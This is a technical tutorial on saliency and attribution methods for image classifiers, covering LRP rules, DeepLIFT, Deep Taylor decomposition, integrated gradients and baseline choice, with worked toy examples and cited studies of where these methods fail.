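Here z⁺ is the contribution if it is positive, z⁻ is the size of the contribution if it is negative, and each is zero otherwise. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions. Under this rule, h₁ passes its whole relevance of 2 to x₁ because x₂ contributed negatively, and h₂ again passes back 2 and 1.

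| Method | Relevance through h₁ | Relevance through h₂ | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP-z | (4, −2) | (2, 1) | (6, −1) |
| z+ rule | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |

Larger values of α and β reintroduce negative relevance, but the condition α − β = 1 conserves the total only at neurons with contributions of both signs. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₂ would pass back 6 instead of 3, because it has no negative contributions to subtract.

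### Did the second input help?

Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 5 to 6, which is consistent with its attribution of −1. The z+ rule gives x₂ +1 instead because the rule keeps x₂'s positive contribution to h₂ and drops its negative contribution to h₁. A z+ map therefore shows only where positive contributions came from, not how the whole score divides among the pixels.

The pixel map also doesn't show that x₂ did both. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate such effects by passing relevance back through one chosen hidden channel at a time. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map mainly highlighted the head. The separate maps distinguished a red spot, black eyes and dotted feathers, and the dotted texture contributed most.

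Some rules also give relevance to inputs that have no effect. Sarpong and Commey list this among LRP's possible failures, along with giving different maps for networks that compute the same function. Both happen in a small network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂), which equals x₁ when the inputs are never negative. At (2, 1) the output is 3 − 1 = 2, and gradient times input correctly gives (2, 0). The z+ rule gives the subtracted neuron no relevance and divides the 2 in proportion to the other neuron's inputs, which gives (1.33, 0.67). The same rule would give (2, 0) for a network that copied x₁ directly.

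### When LRP-z is just gradient times input

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed why LRP-z and gradient times input agree. They rewrote ε-LRP as the input times a modified gradient. At each nonlinear function f, the ordinary chain rule uses the slope of f, while ε-LRP uses the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, both are 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. So apart from the effect of ε, the two methods are identical in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, even if it also uses max-pooling.

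For other nonlinearities, the slope and the ratio of output to input can differ widely. A sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, outputs 0.5025 at z = 0.01. Its slope there is about 0.25, but the ratio is about 50. Ancona and his co-authors found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids, and suspected that such ratios concentrate the attribution on a few features.

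Kindermans and colleagues showed in 2016 that LRP is equivalent to gradient times input for ReLU networks. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) relied on this result in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, using gradient times input in place of LRP in their experiments because it was easier to run on a GPU.

It also means that LRP-z has the same jumps as the gradient. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) added noise of standard deviation 0.00001 to the input of VGG-16. The LRP-z map changed by 1.5%, while the maps from the other rules they tested changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. They also showed that LRP-z belongs to the αβ family if α and β may vary from neuron to neuron. In the example, LRP-z uses α = 2 and β = 1 at h₁, but α = 1 and β = 0 at h₂. The z+ rule avoids the jumps by fixing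 these weights in advance, and so loses the signs that made x₂ count against the output.

### Biases take part of the score

So far the network has had no biases. Suppose the second hidden neuron becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For the input (2, 1), h₂ is now 2 and the output is 4. The gradient hasn't changed, so gradient times input is still (6, −1), which sums to 5 because it leaves out the bias's contribution of −1.

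The LRP-z map depends on whether the neuron's sum in the denominator includes the bias. If it does, the bias receives a relevance of −1 and the map stays at (6, −1). Sarpong and Commey give the rule without the bias, which divides h₂'s relevance of 2 between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 2 to 1 and changes the map to (5.33, −1.33). This map sums to 4 only because the rule has spread the bias's effect over the inputs, and it no longer matches gradient times input.

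Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, account for biases explicitly. They proved that for any ReLU network

S(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂S/∂bⱼ,

where the bⱼ are the biases. In the example, the bias is −1 and the derivative of the output with respect to it is 1, so the two parts are 5 and −1. In practical networks, the largest biases are often implicit ones, such as the averages that batch normalization subtracts to keep activations in a convenient range.

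They also argued that no saliency map can have both completeness and weak dependence, two properties that people expect of it. They define completeness loosely as being able to recover the score from the map and the image. Weak dependence means that the map doesn't change as long as the network behaves like the same linear model. A linear model of D pixels has D weights and a bias, or D + 1 numbers in total, but a map has only D. If the map varies continuously with the weights and bias, different models must therefore share a map, so the map and the image aren't enough to determine the score. A ReLU network without biases is an exception, because its gradient has both properties.

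Their full representation keeps a value for every bias as well as every pixel. To draw it as a picture, which they call FullGrad, they take absolute values, rescale each layer's bias maps to between 0 and 1, enlarge them to the size of the image and add them to the map of gradient times input. Unlike the full representation, the picture does not sum to the score. FullGrad did well in tests of which pixels matter. On ImageNet, blacking out the pixels it ranked lowest changed VGG-16's output less than for any competing method. But a version that kept the signs worked better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing strokes.

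### DeepLIFT: differences from a reference

A bias has the same value for every image, so it cancels if we explain the difference between two images' scores instead of a single score. Shrikumar et al. introduced DeepLIFT, which uses this idea. The user chooses a reference input, such as a black image, and runs it through the network to record every neuron's reference activation. DeepLIFT then divides the difference between the actual and reference scores among the differences in the inputs.

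1. At a linear step, an input's contribution is its weight times its difference from the reference.
2. At a nonlinear function, the Rescale rule uses the ratio Δy/Δx, the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. This replaces the slope.
3. The backward pass multiplies these ratios and weights together, just as the chain rule multiplies derivatives.

For a single ReLU with input x, a bias of −10 and a reference input of zero, the output is 0 at x = 9.9 and 0.1 at x = 10.1. Between these two inputs, the attribution to x under gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10.1, with −10 assigned to the bias. DeepLIFT assigns 0.1 to x when x = 10.1.

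DeepLIFT can also attribute the output to inputs whose gradient is zero. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ + x₂ does, then stays at 1. At (1, 1), the output stays the same if either input changes slightly or if just one is set to zero. Gradient times input gives (0, 0), but DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives (0.5, 0.5). FullGrad would attribute the entire output to the constant 1 outside the ReLU.

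The Rescale rule can also give misleading attributions. For example, the smaller of two numbers can be written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and at (5, 3) Rescale gives (0, 3), as if the larger number didn't matter. Shrikumar and her co-authors added a second rule, RevealCancel, to fix this. It averages the effect of a neuron's positive contributions before and after adding the negative ones, and does the same for the negative contributions. At (5, 3), it gives (1.5, 1.5).

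DeepLIFT's values normally sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference, but Ancona and colleagues found an exception in networks that multiply neurons together, as some recurrent networks do. For ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) at (3, 2), with a zero reference, the Rescale rule gives each input 4, for a total of 8, although the output rises only from 0 to 4.

In the two-input network without biases, DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives (6, −1), the same as LRP-z. With the bias of −1, it gives (5.33, −1.33), the same as the version of LRP-z that leaves out the bias. If the reference is (1, 1) and there is no bias, the reference output is 2 and the map is (3, 0). The second input gets zero because it equals its reference.

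### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition was an attempt to derive LRP's rules instead of choosing them. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) starts from the linear approximation of a function around some other point, x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ),

with the derivatives taken at x̃. If f(x̃) is zero, the terms of the sum divide the whole of f(x) among the inputs. Such an x̃ is a root point. For an image, a good root point would be the same scene with the object removed.

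Finding such an image is difficult, and the nearest root point may differ from the original by an invisible change. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the approximation to one neuron at a time. A neuron has many root points, and each choice leads to a different rule. The neuron h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a value of 1 at (2, 1), and every point with x₁ = x₂ can serve as a root:

| Rule | Root point | Input minus root point | Division of h₁ |
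|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| z+ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| w², which uses the nearest root | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The last column multiplies the difference by the weights, (1, −1). Deep Taylor decomposition originally used the z+ rule for every layer except the first. This rule keeps the root point non-negative, which suits a layer whose inputs come from ReLUs.

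### Why the last layers stop mattering

The z+ rule has a serious flaw, visible even in the two-input network. Under this rule, h₁ sends all of its relevance to x₁, while h₂ sends two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂. So x₂ gets between 0 and 1/3 of the map's total, whatever class we explain.

Adding another layer before the output, with the neurons g₁ = 3h₁ + h₂ and g₂ = h₁ + h₂, narrows the range of x₂'s share across classes from a width of 1/3 to 1/12. For the same input, g₁ sends half of its relevance to each of h₁ and h₂, while g₂ sends a quarter to h₁ and three quarters to h₂. The share of x₂ is therefore 1/6 for a class that depends only on g₁, 1/4 for a class that depends only on g₂, and in between for every other class.

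Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) proved a general version in *When Explanations Lie*. The shares that one layer passes to the next form a matrix without negative entries, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together. As more matrices are multiplied, the columns of the product point in increasingly similar directions. In the limit the product has rank 1, so every column is a multiple of a single vector. Multiplying it by any relevances from the later layers then gives the same map, apart from its scale and possibly its sign. Scaling the map for display removes the difference in scale.

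The theorem describes an endless product and excludes some cases, such as matrices with columns at right angles to each other. Convolutional layers mix only neighboring positions, so their products approach rank 1 more slowly than those of fully connected layers. Sixt and his co-authors therefore tested how far this goes in real networks, using 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers:

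- **Random class.** They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. Their measure of similarity, SSIM, is 1 for identical pictures. It was very close to 1 for the affected methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.
- **Random weights.** They replaced the weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The affected methods' maps stayed almost the same even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers of VGG-16. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50.
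- **Random relevance.** They kept the network and the image fixed, started the backward pass from two random sets of relevances, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. It reached at least 0.99 for every modified backward pass except LRP-z and DeepLIFT, although the αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16.

The affected methods included Deep Taylor decomposition, the z+ rule and the common setting α = 2 and β = 1. PatternAttribution was affected too, though it converged more slowly. Even in a six-layer network, the median cosine similarity for the z+ rule was above 0.999999.

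The random-relevance test is the most direct evidence because it doesn't depend on how similar two pictures look. It shows that the backward pass itself discards information from the later layers. This also fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that positive-only rules make a map look more like the image.

Sixt and his co-authors suggested that so few people had noticed because most images in the standard data sets show one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. Ignoring the class may do little harm in some uses. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local features can be enough to recognize the disease, and there may be little evidence for any other class.

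### What DeepLIFT keeps, and what mixed rules repair

DeepLIFT avoids convergence because it lets positive and negative relevance mix. Negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight, and positive and negative relevance can cancel at the next layer. To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues built a version that sent positive relevance only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights, and it converged, as the theory predicts. LRP-z avoids convergence for a similar reason, since its matrices contain negative entries. Raising α and β far enough also prevents convergence, but it makes the maps noisy.

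A common remedy is to use LRP-z or ε-LRP for the fully connected layers near the output and the αβ rule for the convolutional layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses such a combination to explain classifications of tissue images.

On VGG-16, this makes the map change when the class changes or the weights are randomized, but only coarsely. The fully connected layers can make one region of the map brighter and another darker, while the detail within each region still comes from the early layers. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the later layers can adjust the map on roughly that grid. The combination can help show which object supports a class, but not which detail of the object.

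It does less for ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Before that layer, the network averages each feature over the whole image, so the backward pass sends the same values to all 49 positions of the last feature maps. The convolutions just below mix much of this small 7 × 7 grid, and the saliency maps converge again.

Another remedy subtracts a map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This brings out the small differences that remain, but doesn't restore the information the backward pass lost.

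### What the Deep Taylor derivation guarantees

Users often cite Deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust LRP. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) asked how a method with a mathematical derivation could ignore a network's last layers. They found that the derivation puts too few constraints on the explanations it can justify.

If the root points stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, the method reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and its root point, although one of the method's aims was to find something more stable than a gradient. If the root points move with the layer's input, their derivatives enter the calculation at the next step down. The theory places almost no limits on these derivatives, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any map.

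The derivation also requires each root point to lie in the region where the network is the same linear function as at the input, because the approximation can be badly wrong elsewhere. The usual rules include no check for this. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network and compared the gradients there with those at the inputs. Every rule produced some root points with a different gradient. For the γ rule, which favors positive contributions without dropping the negative ones, only 38.7% had the same gradient. This shows that the rules don't guarantee the condition, but a test on an untrained network doesn't show how large the errors are in a trained one.

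This removes a reason for believing a z+ map without proving the map wrong, and it leaves the choice of rule to the user. Sixt and Landgraf point to a 2019 guide to LRP that advises asking the recipient which kind of explanation is easiest to understand.

Sixt and Landgraf also looked into an apparent counterexample. Arras and colleagues had tested saliency maps on CLEVR, a data set of questions about pictures of simple shapes, and found that the z+ rule was particularly good at highlighting the object relevant to the question. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network and compared 1,000 maps. The maps changed considerably when the question changed, but looked the same whether they explained the right answer or a wrong one.

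This happens because the network combines the question with the image features before its last layers, so the question affects activations that the z+ rule uses. The choice of answer enters only at the output. The maps therefore highlighted the right object without depending on the answer they were supposed to explain. A test that only checks whether a map highlights the right object would miss this.

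### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives gradients and the αβ rules from a game on the network's graph. Two players start at the output and move toward the pixels. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is stops if the neuron was off and otherwise continues. Crossing a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A pixel's value is the total weight of the paths that reach it on the first player's turn minus the total weight of those that reach it on the opponent's turn.

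In the two-input network, the path to x₂ through h₂ has a weight of 1 · 1 = 1 and arrives on the first player's turn. The path through h₁ has a weight of 2 · 1 = 2, but it crosses a negative weight and arrives on the opponent's turn. Subtracting the second path's weight from the first gives −1, the gradient for x₂.

For the αβ rules, the players themselves choose where to go and are rewarded for keeping their choices random. If this reward has the right strength, they choose each route in proportion to its contribution, and α and β weight the positive and negative branches. The proof covers ReLU networks. Gibaru and Nyiri found another common derivation, in which each rule is the conserving flow that best matches a chosen description of the forward pass. Both results show how the rules are related but don't determine which one to use, because the user still has to choose the game or the description.

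The game can also be used to compare two backward passes by their paths instead of their maps, using the Hellinger distance between the probabilities of whole paths. This distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two passes have no path in common. When the researchers randomized a network's weights from the output down, the distance jumped once the first of these layers was randomized and stayed near the level for fully random networks. The maps kept more of their structure. On VGG-16, ε-LRP maps still had a rank correlation of 0.341 with the originals after full randomization. Across images, the distance between paths was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps.

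So two backward computations can differ greatly even if their maps look alike. In the network with the extra layer, relevance follows different paths for a class that uses g₁ and a class that uses g₂, but x₂ gets similar shares of the total, 1/6 in one map and 1/4 in the other. Information about the class is present near the output but fades on the way back to the pixels.

*Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that this doesn't fix the maps. A large distance between paths is also a fairly weak sign that a method is informative, because changing the last layer's weights changes the paths whether or not the change matters for the classification.

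The game has also led to new rules. On VGG-16, a version tuned to place relevance on the object scored 0.685 for the share of relevance inside the object's outline, compared with 0.613 for ε-LRP. But ε-LRP was better at finding the pixels whose removal changed the network's output.

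## Attribution measured from a baseline: integrated gradients

LRP is meant to divide the whole class score among the pixels, but biases contribute to the score and belong to no pixel. In the extreme case, a network consists only of a bias and returns 3 for every image. No pixel affects the score, so every attribution should be zero, but the attributions should also sum to 3. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, use such a constant function to prove that no method can meet both requirements. The contradiction disappears if we attribute the difference between the image's score and a baseline's score instead of the whole score. Here the difference is 3 − 3 = 0, so attributions of zero have the right sum.

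DeepLIFT also measures from a baseline input, but it replaces the chain rule with ratios at each layer. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which instead computes ordinary gradients at many images between the baseline and the input.

### Adding up gradients along a line

Let x be the image and x′ the baseline. The images on the straight line between them are x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1. If the baseline is black, they are darkened copies of the photograph. The attribution of pixel i is

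IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ dα,

where the derivative of the class score S is taken at x′ + α(x − x′). In other words, we multiply the pixel's difference from the baseline by its average derivative along the line.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus:

1. Let g(α) be the class score at the point α on the line, so g(0) = S(x′) and g(1) = S(x).
2. By the chain rule, the slope of g at α is the sum over all pixels of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ.
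3. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is S(x) − S(x′).
4. Integrating the sum in step 2 term by term gives the sum of all the IGᵢ, so the attributions sum to S(x) − S(x′).

The jumps in a ReLU network's derivatives don't affect the proof, because the score is continuous and the line normally crosses only a finite number of them.

Like DeepLIFT, integrated gradients can credit an input whose gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show that plain gradients give such an input no credit.

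This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives 0, even though the input raised the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the gradient from x = 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by 2, the difference between the input and the baseline, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

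The outputs of image classifiers flatten out in a similar way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracked the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, along the path from a black image to a photograph. The output for the correct class rose early and then barely changed. Most of the attribution therefore came from very dark copies of the photograph, which are unlike ordinary training images.

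Programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. In the one-input example, five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) give an attribution of 2 · 2/5 = 0.8, and 25 points give 0.96. By completeness, the attributions should sum to S(x) − S(x′), so a sum far from this difference means that we need more points. Sundararajan et al. found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

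Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same map as gradient times input in any ReLU network without biases. The earlier network, 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), is an example. At the input (2, 1), moving along the line from the baseline multiplies every neuron's sum by α, so no neuron switches on or off and the gradient stays at (3, −1). Both methods therefore give the map (6, −1).

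With a bias of −1, the second neuron becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and is active only on the last two-thirds of the line. The average gradient is (2, −2) + ⅔ · (1, 1) = (2.67, −1.33), so the map is (5.33, −1.33). It sums to the output of 4 and matches DeepLIFT's map.

### The axioms

Sundararajan et al. could not find an experiment to distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network, so they argued from axioms. The table uses Sarpong and Commey's current statement of these axioms.

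| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the image and baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | If the score never depends on a feature, that feature gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to S(x) − S(x′). |
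| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the score, and they have equal values in the image and in the baseline, they get equal attributions. |

Completeness implies sensitivity (a), because if only one feature changes, it must account for the whole difference. Gradient times input fails sensitivity (a) in the one-input example.

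DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance. Consider

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

These two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1) the output is 1. With a zero reference, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because gradients depend only on the function. This is an advantage for explaining the function, but it also means that integrated gradients can't show how a particular network computes its output.

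### Why a straight line?

The completeness proof works for any smooth path from the baseline to the image, and different paths give different attributions. For x₁ · x₂, suppose we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising x₁ first and then x₂. The output stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so the attribution is (0, 1). Raising x₂ first gives (1, 0), and the straight line gives (0.5, 0.5).

Only the last result preserves symmetry. Sundararajan et al. argued that the straight line is the only single path that always does so. On any other path, one feature is ahead of another at some point, and we can construct a symmetric function that changes only there, so the two features receive different credit.

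The argument no longer singles out the straight line if we can average over several paths, as Shapley values do. They use one path for each order in which the features can change from their baseline values to their actual values. For x₁ · x₂, the average of (0, 1) and (1, 0) is again (0.5, 0.5). The two methods give different results for min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. At (1, 3) with a zero baseline, x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line, so integrated gradients gives (1, 0). Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5), because the minimum stays at 0 until both numbers have changed. Sundararajan et al. call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. The objection that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the larger number no credit applies to integrated gradients too.

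Computing Shapley values for images is much harder, because a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels and a single ordering of the pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network. Integrated gradients is the same method as the Aumann-Shapley rule, an older rule from economics for sharing the cost of a project among participants whose demands can vary continuously.

The original uniqueness claims were not entirely correct. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites published counterexamples and gives four replacement results. One uses linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and a combined condition called symmetric monotonicity. Sarpong and Commey note that each such result covers only a class of methods fixed in advance. The axioms are a good reason to use the straight-line path, but they don't make it the only defensible choice.

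*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) reduces noise by replacing the straight path with one that adapts to the network and reveals the least important pixels first. In an example with a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot. But because the path depends on the network, adding two networks together can change the path, so the method generally loses linearity.

### Choosing the baseline

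The axioms don't specify a baseline, and the choice can change the attributions substantially. Sarpong and Commey use x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1) as an example. The correct attributions are (0.5, 0.5) relative to the baseline (0, 0), but (0, 1) relative to (1, 0), because only the second input differs from that baseline.

Sundararajan et al. recommended a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. The second condition matters because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, traces of the change could appear in the map. For images, they suggested an all-black baseline, which they found gave cleaner edges than random noise.

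A black pixel always gets zero attribution from a black baseline, because its difference from the baseline is zero. Suppose a one-pixel model detects dark spots with the score 1 − x, where x is the pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. For a black pixel the score is 1, but the attribution from a black baseline is 0. From a white baseline it is (0 − 1) · (−1) = 1. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the same problem in a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal get no attribution. It also gives the example of a medical model with a baseline of zero for every measurement, where a blood sugar level of zero would get no attribution even though the patient would be in mortal danger.

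The article compares several alternatives:

- **Farthest image.** Each pixel takes the allowed value farthest from its actual value. No pixel gets zero automatically, but the baseline contains the outline of the object.
- **Blurred image.** This removes detail in a natural way, but a pixel that resembles its neighbors barely changes and gets little credit.
- **Random noise.** Some random pixels will happen to match the image, so we have to average the maps from many noisy baselines.
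- **Training images.** Averaging over baselines drawn from the training data gives a method called expected gradients. It needs more samples before the sum becomes accurate.

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, 2020) removes the need to choose a separate baseline by following a path of increasingly blurred copies of the image. The map still depends on comparing the image with the most blurred copy.

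Experiments haven't clearly shown which baseline is best. The 2020 article tested baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how fast the correct class's output fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that a baseline can score better when it resembles the test's method of removing pixels.

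*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) proposes using gradient ascent to find the input for which the network is most undecided among the classes, and using that input as the baseline. On a fully connected digit classifier, this baseline had the highest average score, 0.321, against 0.277 for a version with the same value in every pixel and 0.250 for black. On a ResNet for CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise did slightly better, 0.451 against 0.445. But Tan's test replaces the removed pixels with values from the proposed baseline, so it has the same bias. An input found by optimization could also contain the kind of hidden pattern that Sundararajan et al. warned about.

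A case with a known answer gives stronger evidence. In an altered set of handwritten digits, the brightness of the top left corner encoded the class. Removing that patch confirmed that the network relied on it. Expected gradients highlighted the patch, while an edge detector missed it despite producing a more natural-looking picture of the digit.

### Two networks that differ only in their encoding

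Kindermans and colleagues, in their companion paper on how saliency methods fail, tested what happens when the numbers that represent an image change but the image and the prediction do not. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0. The second network has the same weights, and only the first layer's biases differ. If m is the shift and w is a neuron's weight vector, the new bias is

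b₂ = b₁ − w·m.

The neuron's sum is then w·(x + m) + b₁ − w·m = w·x + b₁, as before. Both networks therefore have the same activations, outputs, gradients and accuracy (98.3%). Kindermans et al. proposed that a saliency method should also give both networks the same map, a requirement they called input invariance.

The gradient passed, as did the two signal methods they tested, Guided Backprop and PatternNet. These methods use only the weights or patterns and the on/off states of the neurons, which are the same in both networks. The attribution methods gave mixed results. Besides subtracting 1 everywhere, Kindermans et al. tried shifts that differed from pixel to pixel, such as a checkered pattern:

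| Attribution method | Same shift for every pixel | Different shifts across pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Map changed | Map changed |
| LRP (Deep Taylor with a zero root point) | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Map changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

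Here "black" means an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data set. When every pixel shifts by −1, that value moves from 0 to −1, so the differences from the baseline stay the same. A checkered shift changes pixels by different amounts, so a baseline with a single value can't match it. PatternAttribution's maps stayed the same because the method relies on covariances, which constant shifts don't change. This strictly holds only if all the averages in its formula cover the same images, and in the two-component formula as printed they don't. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged.

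The two-pixel model has weights (1, −1), so the same shift in both pixels cancels and the bias stays at zero. Subtracting 1 from both pixels turns the image (3, 2) into (2, 1). The output is still 1, but gradient times input changes from (3, −2) to (2, −1). Subtracting 3 instead gives the image (0, −1) and the map (0, 1), which attributes the whole output to the second pixel, even though that pixel carries no information about y.

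We can also choose the shift to produce a particular map. To make gradient times input return a map s for the image x, we need

m = s / gradient − x,

with the division done pixel by pixel. Multiplying the gradient by x + m then gives s. Kindermans et al. used a hand-drawn cat as s and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps of every attribution method they tested except PatternAttribution, including integrated gradients with either baseline.

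### Should the baseline move with the data?

Tan considers the comparison unfair to the zero baseline, because the black baseline moves with the data and the zero baseline doesn't. Zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different pictures, and we should expect them to differ. Tan recovered the original map by moving the zero baseline by the same amount as the images.

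This should work for any shift m. If we add m to both the image and the baseline, their difference doesn't change, and the second network has the same gradients along the new line as the first had along the old one. Tan reports that it fails for shifts that differ from pixel to pixel, and explains this by comparing how uncertain the networks' predictions are on plain gray images. But a checkered shift turns a gray baseline into a checkered one, so the comparison leaves out the baseline we need.

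The cat has a similar explanation. A black baseline in the second network is equivalent to a baseline of black minus m in the first, so the planted pattern enters the map through the baseline.

For integrated gradients, the experiment mainly shows that users should specify the baseline as a picture and convert it to the network's encoding. This is easy to get wrong. Tan rescaled MNIST to values from −0.42 to 2.82, so a baseline of zero was dark gray rather than black. The criticism is more serious for gradient times input and LRP, which have a built-in baseline of zero that users can't change.

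### What a complete attribution doesn't reveal

Even with a sensible baseline, a positive attribution doesn't mean that raising the pixel's value would raise the score. For a model with one input, completeness forces the attribution to be f(x) − f(x′), whatever happens in between. All the functions in this table are 0 at the baseline x′ = 0:

| Function | Attribution at x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly |
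|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | Output rises |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | No change |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | Output falls |
| x − 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | Output falls |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general result about methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods. Suppose a user sees only the attributions and wants to tell apart two ways a model might respond to changes in one feature near the current input, such as rising and falling. By their theorem, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a detection rate above its worst-case false alarm rate, so none is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

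The theorem has two main conditions:

- The feature must have room to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighborhood that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behavior of interest with piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition for piecewise linear behavior, but linear models don't.

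The proof uses the second condition, which lets us fix how the model behaves near the input and then change it farther away until the attribution has any value we like. A black pixel with a black baseline doesn't meet the first condition, but its attribution is still uninformative, since integrated gradients gives that pixel zero for every model.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative for the networks people train in practice. To test such networks, Bilodeau et al. trained ten on each of three image collections, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering a pixel would give the higher output, and another was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance on both.

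Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were too, so the image results don't single out complete methods. On data tables with few features, the local methods sometimes did much better than guessing. In theory, for very small changes, the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete, linear methods still offer no guarantee. This fits the distinction between the families, because both tasks test sensitivity, while integrated gradients divides up a difference from a baseline.

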